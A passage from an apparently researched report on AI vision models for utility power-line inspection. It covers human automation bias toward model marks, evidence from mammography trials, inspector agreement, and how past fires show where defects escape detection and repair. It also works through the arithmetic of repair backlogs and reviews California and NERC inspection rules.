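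Marks can still help overall if they lead inspectors to find more of the marked defects. Suppose a model marks 90 percent of defects, and inspectors' recall on the remaining 10 percent falls by 32 percentage points, as in that study. Inspectors then miss 3.2 more of every 100 defects. To offset this, recall on the marked defects has to rise by more than about 3.6 points (3.2 divided by 0.9). If the model marks only half of the defects, it has to rise by more than 32 points. Overall recall can also improve while recall for one type of damage falls. For example, inspectors could find fewer frayed conductors if the model never marks them.

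*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* offers a more direct test of whether people correct a model. Either an AI system or a radiologist read each case first, and a second radiologist made the final decision. Converted into miss and false-alarm rates, the results were:

| First reader | Misses by first reader | Misses after second reader | False alarms by first reader | False alarms after second reader |
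|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 16.4% | 14.8% | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| Radiologist | 15.7% | 9.3% | 15.5% | 16.4% |

When the AI read first, the second reader cut false alarms by more than a quarter but misses by only a tenth. When a radiologist read first, the second reader cut misses by about 40 percent. These exact differences may not hold elsewhere, because an unusually high share of the study's cases were cancers and its estimate of the AI's recall was uncertain by about eight points either way. Still, people corrected the AI's false alarms much better than its misses, even though they could look at every case.

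Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the bias.

Regular use of AI may also weaken people's skills. At four Polish centers, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study covered only three months before and three months after, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, a utility that plans to return to full human review when its model fails can't assume that its inspectors will be as good as they were before.

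### How far the mammography trial applies

The best evidence that people and models can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers.

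Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes the detection rate from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarizes.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
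| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The most important safety check was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include cancers that screening missed. The AI-supported group had 12 percent fewer, but the true difference could range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20 percent, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not prove a decrease. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

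MASAI supports using a model to decide which photographs get a second look, but not to filter out photographs before a person sees them, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. A utility that copied the design would have one inspector examine every pole and a second examine the most suspicious ones. Most utilities start with one inspector per pole, so this would add work instead of reducing it by 44 percent.

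Other trials come closer to what a utility might do. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. AI support raised the detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, and the result for AI alone was also within the study's accepted limit. This second result is the most encouraging evidence for filtering, but comparing detected cancers leaves out those that every reader missed. Cases the AI selected in ScreenTrustCAD also went to a consensus conference before any final decision.

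Screening mammograms are more uniform than photographs of poles. They usually show the same four views, and radiologists look for one disease in them, while an inspector looks for dozens of kinds of damage in changing light. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a missed cancer often causes symptoms within a few years, but a cracked insulator may show no sign of trouble until it fails.

A utility could still run a trial like MASAI. Each year, PG&E's aerial program inspects more than twice as many structures in the High Fire Threat District as there were women in that trial. PG&E could randomly assign these structures to inspection with or without the model, then send ground inspectors to check a sample from each group for missed defects.

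It would need to count those misses again after each update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which surfaced later, the share barely changed, at 44.5 percent compared with 45.0 percent before. A utility that tests new versions only on inspectors' tags could see a similar improvement and wrongly conclude that the model had also become better at finding defects inspectors miss.

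### How often inspectors agree

Standard double reading in MASAI had a recall of 73.8 percent, which gave the researchers a human baseline. Filsinger Energy Partners reported no recall figure for PG&E's inspectors. Find rates, cancellations and checks of open tags can't reveal a defect that nobody tagged. PG&E's planned double-blind comparison on 20,000 poles could provide an estimate of their recall, but it had produced no results by the monitor's May report.

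*An annotation assistant for monitoring the electrical grid using aerial images* (Benlliure-Jimenez, Penate-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a Spanish study, found that two experts did not fully agree even on a much easier task. They separately drew boxes around electrical towers, which are far larger than cracked insulators, in 1,000 helicopter photographs. One drew 1,266 boxes and the other 1,333, and 1,133 pairs matched. If every unmatched box contained a real tower that the other expert had overlooked, the experts missed about 14 and 9 percent, respectively, of the towers that at least one of them found. Some mismatches probably came from the experts drawing different boxes around the same tower, which would make the real miss rates lower.

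Utilities should be careful about how they report agreement. Suppose two inspectors examine 1,000 poles, each reports 10 defects, and they have five in common. They agree on 990 poles, or 99 percent, but each inspector reported only half of the other's defects. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

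Chance agreement here is 0.01² + 0.99², or 98.02 percent, so kappa is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Spanish experts had a kappa of 0.874. But two inspectors can agree perfectly and still miss the same defects, so a utility also needs cases where it knows the right answer.

### Making human review more reliable

Inspectors should record their findings before they see the model's marks. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites experiments in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks appeared at the start instead of after a first decision. Working independently first also makes the inspectors' errors less like the model's, though it saves no labor.

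Inspectors can also receive photographs of known defects among their ordinary work. Airports already do this by projecting images of guns or explosives into scans of real bags, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score is too low has to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such images also improve detection. The researchers asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10 percent of the real displays. About half of the students got 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a T. The others got 50 in a single block, half of them with a T. Everyone received feedback after each extra display. Both groups found more of the rare letters than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms remained rare.

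The added targets have to resemble the real ones. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays. Adding photographs of broken insulators may therefore do little to help inspectors find frayed conductors. Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve recall over double screening.

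A utility can use known defects to measure inspectors' performance, even if the defects don't improve it. At PG&E's find rate, an inspector who reviews 25 poles a day would find an A-grade defect about once every 17 working days. Adding one pole with a known urgent defect each day would provide about 250 tests a year, enough to estimate a miss rate of 10 percent to within about four points. Some of the photographs should show defects that an earlier inspector overlooked, or the test will be too easy. Evans and colleagues used images of cancers that radiologists had originally missed. The utility also has to keep the test cases out of its repair queue.

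Limits on workload may help because attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering. SDG&E's desktop reviewers examined up to 1,000 images a day, or about one every 29 seconds over eight hours. No experiment described here identifies a safe daily number, and making people slow down has not eliminated the higher miss rate for rare targets in the laboratory. A utility could set its own limit by testing how many hours inspectors can work before they begin to miss more known defects.

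Auditors can look for missed defects in a random sample of the photographs the model did not flag. They should not know what the model or the first inspector decided, and the sample should also include known defects. If they find 80 percent of the known defects, the utility can divide the number of misses they report by 0.8 to get a better estimate, provided the known defects are about as hard to see as the missed ones.

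### WISCAS and directed sampling

A utility can also direct people toward photographs from which the model is likely to learn the most. Benlliure-Jimenez and colleagues built a system called WISCAS to do this while still having a person look at every image. An inspection company already uses it commercially. The system finds towers, not defects, and works in rounds of 1,000 images:

1. A detector trains on the images people have labeled so far.
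2. The program groups images by their surroundings and draws 10,000 unlabeled ones, giving extra weight to the less common groups.
3. The detector draws boxes around the towers it finds in these images.
4. The program sends the images with the most confident boxes to a quick check. It sends a second set, chosen for uncertainty, variety and a manageable number of towers, to full labeling.
5. In the quick check, a person accepts or rejects all the boxes in an image at once. Rejected images go to full labeling.
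6. The corrected images join the training data, and the next round begins.

The better the detector does in one quick check, the more images WISCAS sends to the next. In a simulation with 40,000 images, WISCAS reduced human work from 27.68 hours to 10.24. Most of the saving came from checking boxes instead of drawing them. A simpler version that picked images at random took 12.15 hours.

The simulation by Benlliure-Jimenez and colleagues did not test their claim that having people review every image guarantees correct labels, and they acknowledge that WISCAS does not explicitly manage human labeling errors. The simulated reviewer compared each box with the right answer and so never accepted a wrong one. A real person spends about 0.4 seconds checking an image with one tower. As the detector improves, wrong boxes become rarer, and people may become more likely to accept them out of habit.

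WISCAS handles possible misses more cautiously than a filter does. If the detector finds nothing in an image, a person has to label it in full instead of doing the quick check. This adds little work when nearly every photograph contains a tower. But most photographs of power equipment contain no defect, so a version of WISCAS that looked for damage would send most of them to full review and lose nearly all of the time saving.

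The sampling method is more useful for defects. WISCAS sorts images into 20 groups and gives each group this chance of supplying the next image:

chance = 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × the group's share of all images

A group with 1 percent of the images gets 3 percent of the sample. A utility could use the same formula to choose unflagged photographs for an audit, grouping them by region, wire type and camera. Auditors would see more of the unusual equipment on which the model has had little training, and every photograph would still have a known chance of selection. To estimate the total number of misses, the utility would have to reverse the weighting, counting each miss in the 1 percent group a third as much as in an ordinary random sample.

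## Where in the process dangerous defects are lost

Better detection prevents a disaster only if the utility would otherwise have failed to detect the defect. A dangerous defect can escape repair in four ways:

- No one photographs it, or no camera gets close enough to show it.
- It is in a photograph or in an inspector's view, but no one recognizes it.
- Someone recognizes it but grades it too low.
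- The utility knows about it but does not repair it in time.

A vision model is most useful when a defect is photographed but not recognized. It can sometimes help grade defects, but it can't help when a defect is never photographed or no crew is sent to fix it. Official investigations of past disasters and PG&E's records of smaller failures give some idea of how often recognition was the problem.

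### Damage no one photographed closely

On November 8, 2018, a worn steel hook snapped on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower. A live cable swung against the tower, and the arc started the Camp Fire, according to KQED's *State Probe Says PG&E Missed Deadly Flaw on Line* (2019). The fire killed 85 people and destroyed almost 19,000 buildings. The Daily Beast's *PG&E Had Systemic ‘Pattern’ of Poor Maintenance* reports that PG&E crews had examined the line from the ground and the air in recent years, but no one had climbed this tower since at least 2001.

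According to NBC Bay Area, investigators at California's utility regulator concluded that a climbing inspection "could have identified the worn C-hook before it failed." They also said that wear on the tower's arms should have prompted PG&E to check other steel parts, and that the company's own policy required climbing inspections of towers with recurring problems.

Close photographs might have been enough to reveal the wear. ABC10 later zoomed in on a hook with the same function on another tower of the line, and its pictures showed that the hook and the hole it hung from had cut into each other. PG&E found worn holes that posed an immediate safety issue on 13 of the line's towers.

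A vision model could have compared every hook on the line in the same way, but only if someone had first taken pictures that showed the wear. An inspector might well have caught the wear in those pictures too, so most of the benefit would have come from taking the pictures.

PG&E's 2025 pilot of close-up photography suggests that regular drone flights still miss defects. The pilot produced 85 new tags across 1,550 spans, or about one unrecorded defect for every 18 spans. Most were minor (63 E tags and 15 F tags), but seven were A-grade, or one for every 221 spans.

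Most of the A-grade damage was mid-span, and regular flights concentrate on the structures, so even a better model might not have found any of it in the older photographs. However, some of the damage may have been new, and Filsinger Energy Partners did not report how many of the 85 conditions were visible in older photographs.

PG&E has also tried using outages to decide where to take photographs. In 2025 it flew drones along nine circuits that had many outages of unknown cause. Inspectors found 86 high-priority conditions, all but three of them involving equipment. Five were A tags, 13 were X tags and 68 were B tags.

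### Damage in view that no one recognized

On February 7, 2009, a live wire broke near Kilmore East, in the Australian state of Victoria, and started a fire that killed 119 people. The 2009 Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission found that the wire had failed from metal fatigue beside the fitting that attached it to a pole, and that the fitting was not seated properly. An inspector had checked the pole about a year earlier without noticing the fault.

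A vision model trained on such fittings might have flagged the badly seated one, since it was on the outside of the equipment and a close photograph could have shown it. The fatigue would have been harder to detect before any strands broke. Training the model would have required correctly labeled examples, which inspectors who did not recognize the fault could not have supplied.

Before a much smaller PG&E fire in September 2023, inspectors had recorded a hazard but missed the dangerous part of it. They had written three tags on one transmission line where a customer's fence stood within eight feet of the equipment, but had not noticed that the fence was touching a steel pole. Contact with a bird energized the pole and the fence, and a two-acre fire followed. PG&E then found 43 open tags for metal touching steel structures.

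PG&E's inspection documents had not listed fences touching poles as a way for fires to start, so before 2023 no one would have had a reason to train a model to look for them, although a model could learn to do so. The tags also did not reliably reach the staff who deal with landowners. PG&E has since revised the documents and now assigns each new tag to one of those staff within 24 hours.

No official investigation appears to have traced a grid fire or blackout to a defect that a vision model missed. This is only weak evidence that the models are safe, because the Camp Fire and the Kilmore East fire happened before utilities used such models routinely, and no large California utility is known to let a model clear photographs on its own. An investigator would also need the utility's model records to identify a miss.

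### Damage graded too low

Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed PG&E's investigations of 39 ignitions from March to September 2025. In two of them, the equipment that failed had an open E tag for the condition that caused the failure.

One low-liquid fuse failed 12 days after PG&E created its tag. The company requires repairs within one day for an A tag and seven days for an X tag, so either grade would have set the deadline before the failure. The inspector had followed the rules, because PG&E had lowered the grade for this condition in 2024. Its risk committee had judged that waiting was about as risky as replacing the fuse, which often requires crews to replace the crossarm and the pole as well.

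A model that detected every such fuse and applied PG&E's rules perfectly would have graded this one E too. Measuring how much liquid was left could make the model more useful, because PG&E is still working out which of these fuses to replace first and has hired a contractor to help set liquid-level thresholds.

The other open tag was for the badly installed clamp that workers had reassessed three times without finding any change. Its repair deadline had passed in June 2022, about three years before the ignition. Software that compared old and new photographs would probably have found no change either, because the defect dated from the clamp's installation.

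PG&E's rules can also change sharply. Its 2026 inspection manual raised the minimum grade for improperly installed ties, which hold the wire to the insulator, from E, the second-lowest grade, to A, which denotes an emergency. Under the previous edition, a correctly detected defect of this kind could therefore have received only an E.

Even a correct grade can become too low while the tag waits. The monitor's visits to 400 structures with open E tags give some idea of how often this happens, although the monitor deliberately chose many older tags. The table compares those visits with all open E tags in the High Fire Threat District at the end of 2025:

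| Year of tag | Open E tags | Structures visited | Referred to PG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 or earlier | 1,886 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 15,462 | 62 | 8 |
| 2020 | 6,301 | 32 | 1 |
| 2021 | 10,744 | 42 | 6 |
| 2022 | 16,237 | 78 | 3 |
| 2023 | 36,707 | 106 | 1 |
| 2024–2025 | 115,166 | 27 | 0 |

The five poles that PG&E upgraded all had tags from 2019 to 2021. The company said the other 14 were still on its list for replacement. The monitor visited 136 structures with tags from those years, so PG&E upgraded 3.7 percent of them. If the same share applied to all 32,507 open tags of that age, about 1,200 would need a higher grade.

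That estimate is rough. It is based on only five upgrades, so the true number could plausibly be from 400 to 2,700, and the monitor does not appear to have chosen the structures at random. The visits in the table also add up to 350 instead of 400. If the 50 missing visits were all to structures with tags from 2019 to 2021, the estimate would fall to about 900.

Even 900 would be large compared with the 2,134 X tags that PG&E's aerial inspectors wrote in the district in all of 2025. PG&E could find many of these worsening defects by looking again at poles already on its list, without a better detector. A model could help sort recent photographs of those poles by visible deterioration.

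### Defects the utility already knew about

The Smokehouse Creek fire burned more than a million acres of the Texas Panhandle in 2024 and killed two people. A Texas House committee found that it started when a decayed power pole broke. A contractor for Xcel Energy, which owned the pole, had inspected it earlier that year and marked it for replacement. A vision model could have added little, because the utility already had the inspection result.

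A warning came almost seven years before the fire on March 20, 2025, at North Hyde, a substation in west London. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, traces the fire to a bushing, an insulated connection that carries current into a transformer. Moisture most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit, which ignited the transformer's oil. The outage affected 71,655 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of March 21.

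In July 2018, an oil sample from the bushing had shown moisture at the most serious level. According to guidance from National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the transformer, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault" and the bushing needed to be replaced. Staff recorded the reading in the company's system, but no one took the required action.

The transformer had to be switched off for basic maintenance, which could have given staff another chance to sample the oil. National Grid scheduled this work several times:

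| Planned date | Why it did not happen |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Grid put other, higher-risk work first |
| October 2022 | A neighboring transformer developed a problem |
| September 2024 | A defect at a nearby substation meant North Hyde had to stay in service |
| May 2025 | National Grid moved the work to November 2025 to make better use of its staff and equipment, and the fire came first |

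While the maintenance was overdue, staff surveyed the transformer every three months with thermal cameras and equipment that detects radio interference. They found no concerns in December 2024, and the next survey was due three days after the fire. NESO says these surveys could not have identified the moisture, though they might have picked up problems it caused. The moisture would also not have been visible from outside. A vision model could have helped only if the thermal images contained a sign of trouble that staff missed.

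Searching the company's own records for serious readings with no matching repair would have been more useful, and could have identified the bushing. National Grid issued clearer instructions on oil sampling in December 2020 but did not require staff to check old results. The company's score for the transformer's age and condition gave no warning because it left out bushings. The transformer scored 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its life.

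The substation also had a known defect in its fire suppression system, which a 2022 review found was not working. An assessment in July 2024 led to a high-priority action to service the pump, but this was still outstanding when the transformer caught fire. NESO could not establish whether a working system would have limited the damage.

An independent audit later found National Grid's maintenance practices broadly good. But in its letter on the *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), the British energy regulator Ofgem asked the company to follow up deferred maintenance more promptly, review its target dates for repairing defects and improve its compliance with oil testing for bushings.

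PG&E has had similar trouble in its substations. California's grid operator reviewed seven of them in 2025 and found that PG&E had finished about 10 percent of periodic maintenance tasks between eight days and two years late. The operator has raised concerns about battery maintenance since 2014, but in 2023 and 2024 PG&E spent about $43,000 of the $6.9 million authorized for replacing batteries before they failed.

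### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire of January 2025 killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses, according to Taxin and Weber (2026) in *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*. In August 2026, after an 18-month investigation with the state's fire agency, the Los Angeles County Fire Department (2026) concluded that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Southern California Edison tower had caused the fire. Brush below the tower caught fire within 12 seconds, according to Firehouse's *Arc from Tower Sparked Deadly '25 Eaton Fire, Probe Shows*. An Edison spokesperson said the company had acknowledged that its equipment was probably associated with the ignition (Taxin and Weber, 2026).

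Eaton does not yet belong in any of the four groups, because a finding that a tower arced does not by itself mean that an inspection missed damage. Idle lines also carry a risk that photographs can't show. A live line nearby can induce a voltage in an idle one, which may then arc if it has a fault, has damaged insulation, or touches vegetation. In 2025, PG&E removed eight of its 20 idle transmission lines and divided eight others into separate sections to reduce this risk, measures that don't depend on anyone spotting a defect.

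### How many ignitions better detection could prevent

The utility already knew about the defect at both Smokehouse Creek and North Hyde, but a few famous disasters are a poor guide to how often this happens. The 39 PG&E ignitions give a broader picture, although they too cover only selected incidents:

| Suspected cause | Ignitions |
|---|---|
| Contact with vegetation | 14 |
| Equipment failure | 13 |
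| Crew restored power to a line that still had a fault after vegetation contact | 5 |
| Utility activity or improper construction | 5 |
| Contact by a third party | 1 |
| Unknown | 1 |

Equipment failure and utility work account for 18 of the ignitions. Two of these, the low fuse and the badly installed clamp, had open tags. The other 16 had no open tag related to the cause, so better detection might have helped with some of them. By this count, lack of detection is a much more common problem than known defects left in place.

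But 16 is an upper limit, because where a tag is missing, there may have been nothing to see. PG&E attributes most failures of primary conductors, the higher-voltage wires on its distribution lines, to metal fatigue, which may not be visible until strands break. In another of its 2025 investigations, workers had put too little corrosion inhibitor on a connector, which might not show in a photograph of the finished connector.

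Better detection could also help prevent ignitions like the five that occurred after crews restored power. Before switching a line back on, crews patrol it for whatever caused the outage, and PG&E's corrective plans include training to keep them from missing faults on complicated circuits. A drone with a model that recognizes branches on wires could help with that search, although the task differs from routine inspection and the drone would have to work quickly.

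Electrical sensors can find problems that no camera shows. PG&E estimates that its monitoring devices and smart meters prevented 17 ignitions in 2025, 13 of them through smart meter data. This estimate depends on the company's judgment of which faults would have started a fire.

### How false alarms lengthen the repair queue

When a utility finds more damage, its repair crews have more work. PG&E keeps a running twelve-month count of its most urgent inspection tags and equipment failures. The count passed its warning level soon after PG&E adopted the measure in December 2024 and has stayed above it since. PG&E attributes the increase to heavier use of the new X grade than it had forecast and to changes in how it inspects, including a shift from ground to aerial inspections, which find more defects. It does not think its equipment is getting worse.

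Real defects belong in the repair queue, but false alarms also take up crew time if reviewers do not cancel them first. Suppose crews can make 100 repairs a week, 90 new defects arrive each week and 1,000 are already waiting. The backlog shrinks by ten a week and disappears in 100 weeks. Now suppose a model adds ten false tags a week, and each takes a crew half as long as a real repair. The crews lose five repairs a week, so the backlog takes 200 weeks to clear. In general:

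weeks to clear the backlog = B / (C − D − w × F)

Here B is the number of defects waiting, C is the number of repairs crews can make in a week, D is the number of new defects a week, F is the number of false tags a week, and w is the time a false tag takes divided by the time a normal repair takes. With 20 false tags a week, the denominator would be zero and the backlog would never clear.

A longer queue increases risk because each defect has more time to fail. In the 100-week case, the backlog averages 500 defects, for a total of 50,000 weeks of waiting. In the 200-week case, the total is 100,000. If every waiting defect has the same small chance of failing each week, about twice as many will fail before crews reach them, even though the model increased the number of tags by only 11 percent.

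Crews don't take tags in the order they arrive. If they repair the most urgent defects first, a false E tag barely delays an A repair. A false A tag does more harm, because a crew has to postpone other work to respond within a day. PG&E has protected its more urgent work reasonably well. It completed 81 percent of B tags on time in 2025, up from 48 percent in 2024. At the end of 2025 it had no overdue B tags, but it still had about 202,500 open E tags in the High Fire Threat District, more than 87,000 of them from 2023 or earlier.

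Ranking defects by urgency works only if the utility knows which ones are urgent. At North Hyde, National Grid postponed the 2021 maintenance to prioritize work it considered higher-risk, although its records already contained a reading that indicated an imminent fault.

More crews may not be enough to shorten the queue, because some jobs also need permits or access to land. In February 2026, PG&E had about 167,000 unresolved obstacles to its tree work. Environmental permits accounted for about 35 percent, and 24 percent of the obstacles had lasted more than 360 days.

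Correct flags lengthen the queue too. If the model in the example found four real defects a week that inspectors had missed, as well as its ten false ones, the backlog would shrink by only one a week and take 1,000 weeks to clear. The utility would still be better off knowing about those four defects, since they were on the poles anyway and crews could repair the urgent ones first. It needs to remove the false tags, and if reviewers cancelled nine of the ten before they reached a crew, the backlog would clear in about 182 weeks.

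## What regulators require and who answers for a missed defect

A model that inspects power lines is subject to inspection rules, which govern how often a utility checks its equipment and how soon it repairs damage, and to AI rules, which govern how companies build and use models. California's general orders, North American reliability standards, British guidance and the European Union's AI Act do not specify what share of dangerous defects a filter may miss, although that is the most important number for a filter. Instead, the law makes the utility pay for most of the harm after a defect has caused it.

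### California's inspection and repair deadlines

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets maximum intervals between inspections in General Order 165. In a patrol, staff walk, drive or fly past the equipment and look for obvious damage. CPUC's *General Order 165 Annual Reports by Utilities* gives the maximum interval between patrols as one year in cities and in Southern California's high fire threat areas, and two years in rural areas. The table in CPUC's *GO 165* (2017) also requires a detailed inspection of overhead transformers, switches and wires at least every five years.

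These intervals are upper limits. The order also requires inspections "as necessary" for safe and reliable operation, so a utility can't justify ignoring a failing pole by arguing that the five-year interval hasn't ended.

General Order 165 describes a detailed inspection as a careful examination of individual pieces of equipment, with each one's condition rated and recorded. It doesn't specify what share of defects the examination has to find, or whether a model's output counts as an examination if no person looks at the photograph. A utility could argue that the model examined and rated the equipment, and the commission could reply that an empty list of detections is not a rating.

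SDG&E has not had to test this. Kaminsky describes the General Order 165 inspections as the company's baseline and drone flights as a discretionary addition. If SDG&E's second reader misses a cracked insulator, the company still complies with the inspection intervals as long as its ground inspections are on time.

Under a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) order, utilities must keep records of patrols and detailed inspections for at least ten years and let commission staff examine them. The order does not mention model versions, thresholds or scores.

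Repair deadlines come from Rule 18 of General Order 95, the state's construction and maintenance rules for overhead lines. CPUC's *Decision Approving a Settlement Agreement That Amends Rule 18 of General Order* (2018) cut the longest deadline for a level 2 problem from 59 months to 36. Energy Safety, as the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety calls itself, has a separate and often shorter set of deadlines for problems it raises in a formal notice. They appear in Energy Safety's *Performance Guidelines* (2025):

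| Problem | Deadline under Rule 18 | Nearest deadline in an Energy Safety notice |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, or "severe" | Immediate action | Immediate |
| Level 2 fire hazard, or "moderate," in tier 3 | 6 months | 2 months |
| Level 2 fire hazard, or "moderate," in tier 2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Other level 2 | Up to 36 months | 6 months if it affects worker safety |
| Level 3, or "minor" | 60 months, with exceptions | 12 months |

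The two scales do not match exactly, but a utility may have three times as long to fix a tier 3 fire hazard it found itself as it would to fix one the state found.

A defect that nobody finds has no repair deadline. An earlier version of Rule 18, in CPUC's *Adopted Revisions to General Orders 95, 165, and 166*, required a timeline for repairs "following the identification" of a hazard, and the current deadlines also depend on discovery. If a utility finds 100 level 2 defects and repairs them all on time, it will have no late repairs on record, whether its model missed five other defects or 500.

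A model that sorts photographs may flag one weeks before an inspector opens it. If the utility counts the deadline from the inspector's review, a 30-day backlog adds a month to the six months allowed in tier 3. For a level 1 defect, a month's delay defeats the purpose of the rule. It is safer to count from the model's flag and cancel the deadline if the inspector finds nothing wrong.

### What the wildfire plans measure

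California Public Utilities Code section 8386, as published by CounselStack, requires electric companies to operate their lines in a way that minimizes the risk of catastrophic wildfire and to submit a plan for doing so at least once every four years. Energy Safety reviews the plans, and the targets in an approved plan are binding. Approval doesn't excuse a company from its other legal duties, as the CPUC noted when it ratified PG&E's 2025 update.

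Energy Safety can be demanding about inspections. In June 2025 it sent back PG&E's plan for 2026 to 2028 with 12 critical issues to fix. One was that PG&E had set no target for aerial scans, which supplement its detailed inspections. None of the issues concerned vision models.

PG&E (2025) responded with separate targets for the two kinds of inspection and reported how often each finds problems:

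| Inspection | Poles in 2026 | Level 1 find rate | Level 2 find rate | Level 3 find rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial scan | 50,000 | 0.12% | 0.66% | 0.00% |
| Detailed | 300,000 | 0.15% | 15.96% | 0.95% |

Together, the inspections are supposed to reach 57 percent "eyes on risk," the share of modeled wildfire risk at the poles PG&E inspects that year. A pole counts whether it gets a scan or a detailed inspection, although detailed inspections found level 2 problems 24 times as often. Part of that gap may be deliberate, since the two methods found level 1 problems at similar rates and scans may concentrate on urgent damage. The figures for detailed inspections also come only from ground inspections. Because eyes on risk measures only where PG&E looked, it could stay at 57 percent even if a filter cleared every photograph.

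The plan's quality checks have a similar weakness. PG&E will treat scans and detailed inspections as a single population, so the overall pass rate could be high even if many scans failed. Scans make up one-seventh of the 2026 total. If 95 percent of a representative sample passed, including every detailed inspection, only 65 percent of the scans in it would have passed. PG&E could avoid this by publishing separate pass rates for scans and detailed inspections, and it could also publish a separate rate for inspections that used a model.

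In its draft approval that November, Energy Safety (2025) still faulted PG&E for lacking basic documentation on the scans. The agency issued final approvals for SDG&E, PG&E and Southern California Edison in February 2026, according to its *2026-28 Base Wildfire Mitigation Plans (WMP)*. In announcing PG&E's approval, it noted the company's plans to use machine learning to judge the health of its equipment but mentioned no test the models would have to pass. In the SDG&E announcement, it asked for better risk models but did not refer to the company's inspection models. Energy Safety (2026) called Edison a leader in asset inspections.

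Short announcements leave out much of what reviewers examine. The list of critical issues is better evidence of the regulator's priorities because PG&E had to resolve each one before approval. The regulator held up the plan over a missing target for 50,000 scans, but not over a missing error rate for a model.

Those reviews used plan guidelines from February 2025, which require utilities to report a find rate for each severity level. Energy Safety adopted new guidelines on November 25, 2026, after public comments and a workshop. For vision models, the important change would be a requirement to estimate missed defects at each severity level, separately from the find rate.

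Energy Safety's enforcement powers also depend on the approved plan, because its performance guidelines define a deficiency as a failure to carry out that plan. A utility that promises to deploy eight models and does so has met that target, even if the models miss half of all broken conductors. But if it promises 95 percent recall and achieves 80 percent, the regulator can issue a notice and require new inspections. A utility therefore takes on more legal risk by promising a level of performance than by promising a number of models.

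PG&E's target for reducing its repair backlog sensibly keeps the backlog from growing, but it creates another awkward incentive by making it more expensive to find defects. For 2027, the company has to close 1.53 tags for every one it created in its fire-risk areas in 2025 and 2026. If a new model led inspectors to write 1,000 additional tags in 2026, PG&E would have to close 1,530 more.

Spending rules may require utilities to measure their models' performance before safety rules do. A 2025 state law, SB 254, requires utilities to show how much ignition risk each dollar of spending removes, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. The CPUC has also told SDG&E to include benefit-cost ratios in future requests for inspection spending. To calculate a detector's benefit, a utility has to estimate how many more defects are found when the detector is used alongside inspectors, or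 how many fewer are found if it replaces them.

### Reliability standards and federal guidance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, generally equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. Most of the poles that California utilities photograph carry lower-voltage lines and fall outside NERC's authority.

Even for transmission lines, NERC has no nationwide standard for finding cracked insulators or worn hooks. Its standard PRC-005 sets maintenance intervals for equipment such as protective relays and substation batteries, and its CIP standards protect control systems from cyberattack and sabotage. In the West, a regional standard, FAC-501-WECC, requires owners of major transmission paths to have a maintenance and inspection plan and follow it, but doesn't specify what share of defects the inspections must find.

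NERC's tree standard, FAC-003, shows how a rule could regulate results. Owners of the lines it covers, mostly at 200 kilovolts and above, must inspect them for vegetation every calendar year, with no more than 18 months between inspections. They must also keep trees at least a minimum distance from the lines. Apart from exceptions such as natural disasters, a tree closer than that is a violation even if no inspector noticed it. A utility could use a model to look for trees, but the model's good test score would not excuse a violation.

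This approach would be harder to apply to a conductor, because metal fatigue inside a wire may be impossible to see, whereas anyone can measure the distance to a branch. A rule that made every failed wire a violation would encourage utilities to replace old wire, but it would also punish them for defects no inspection could have found.

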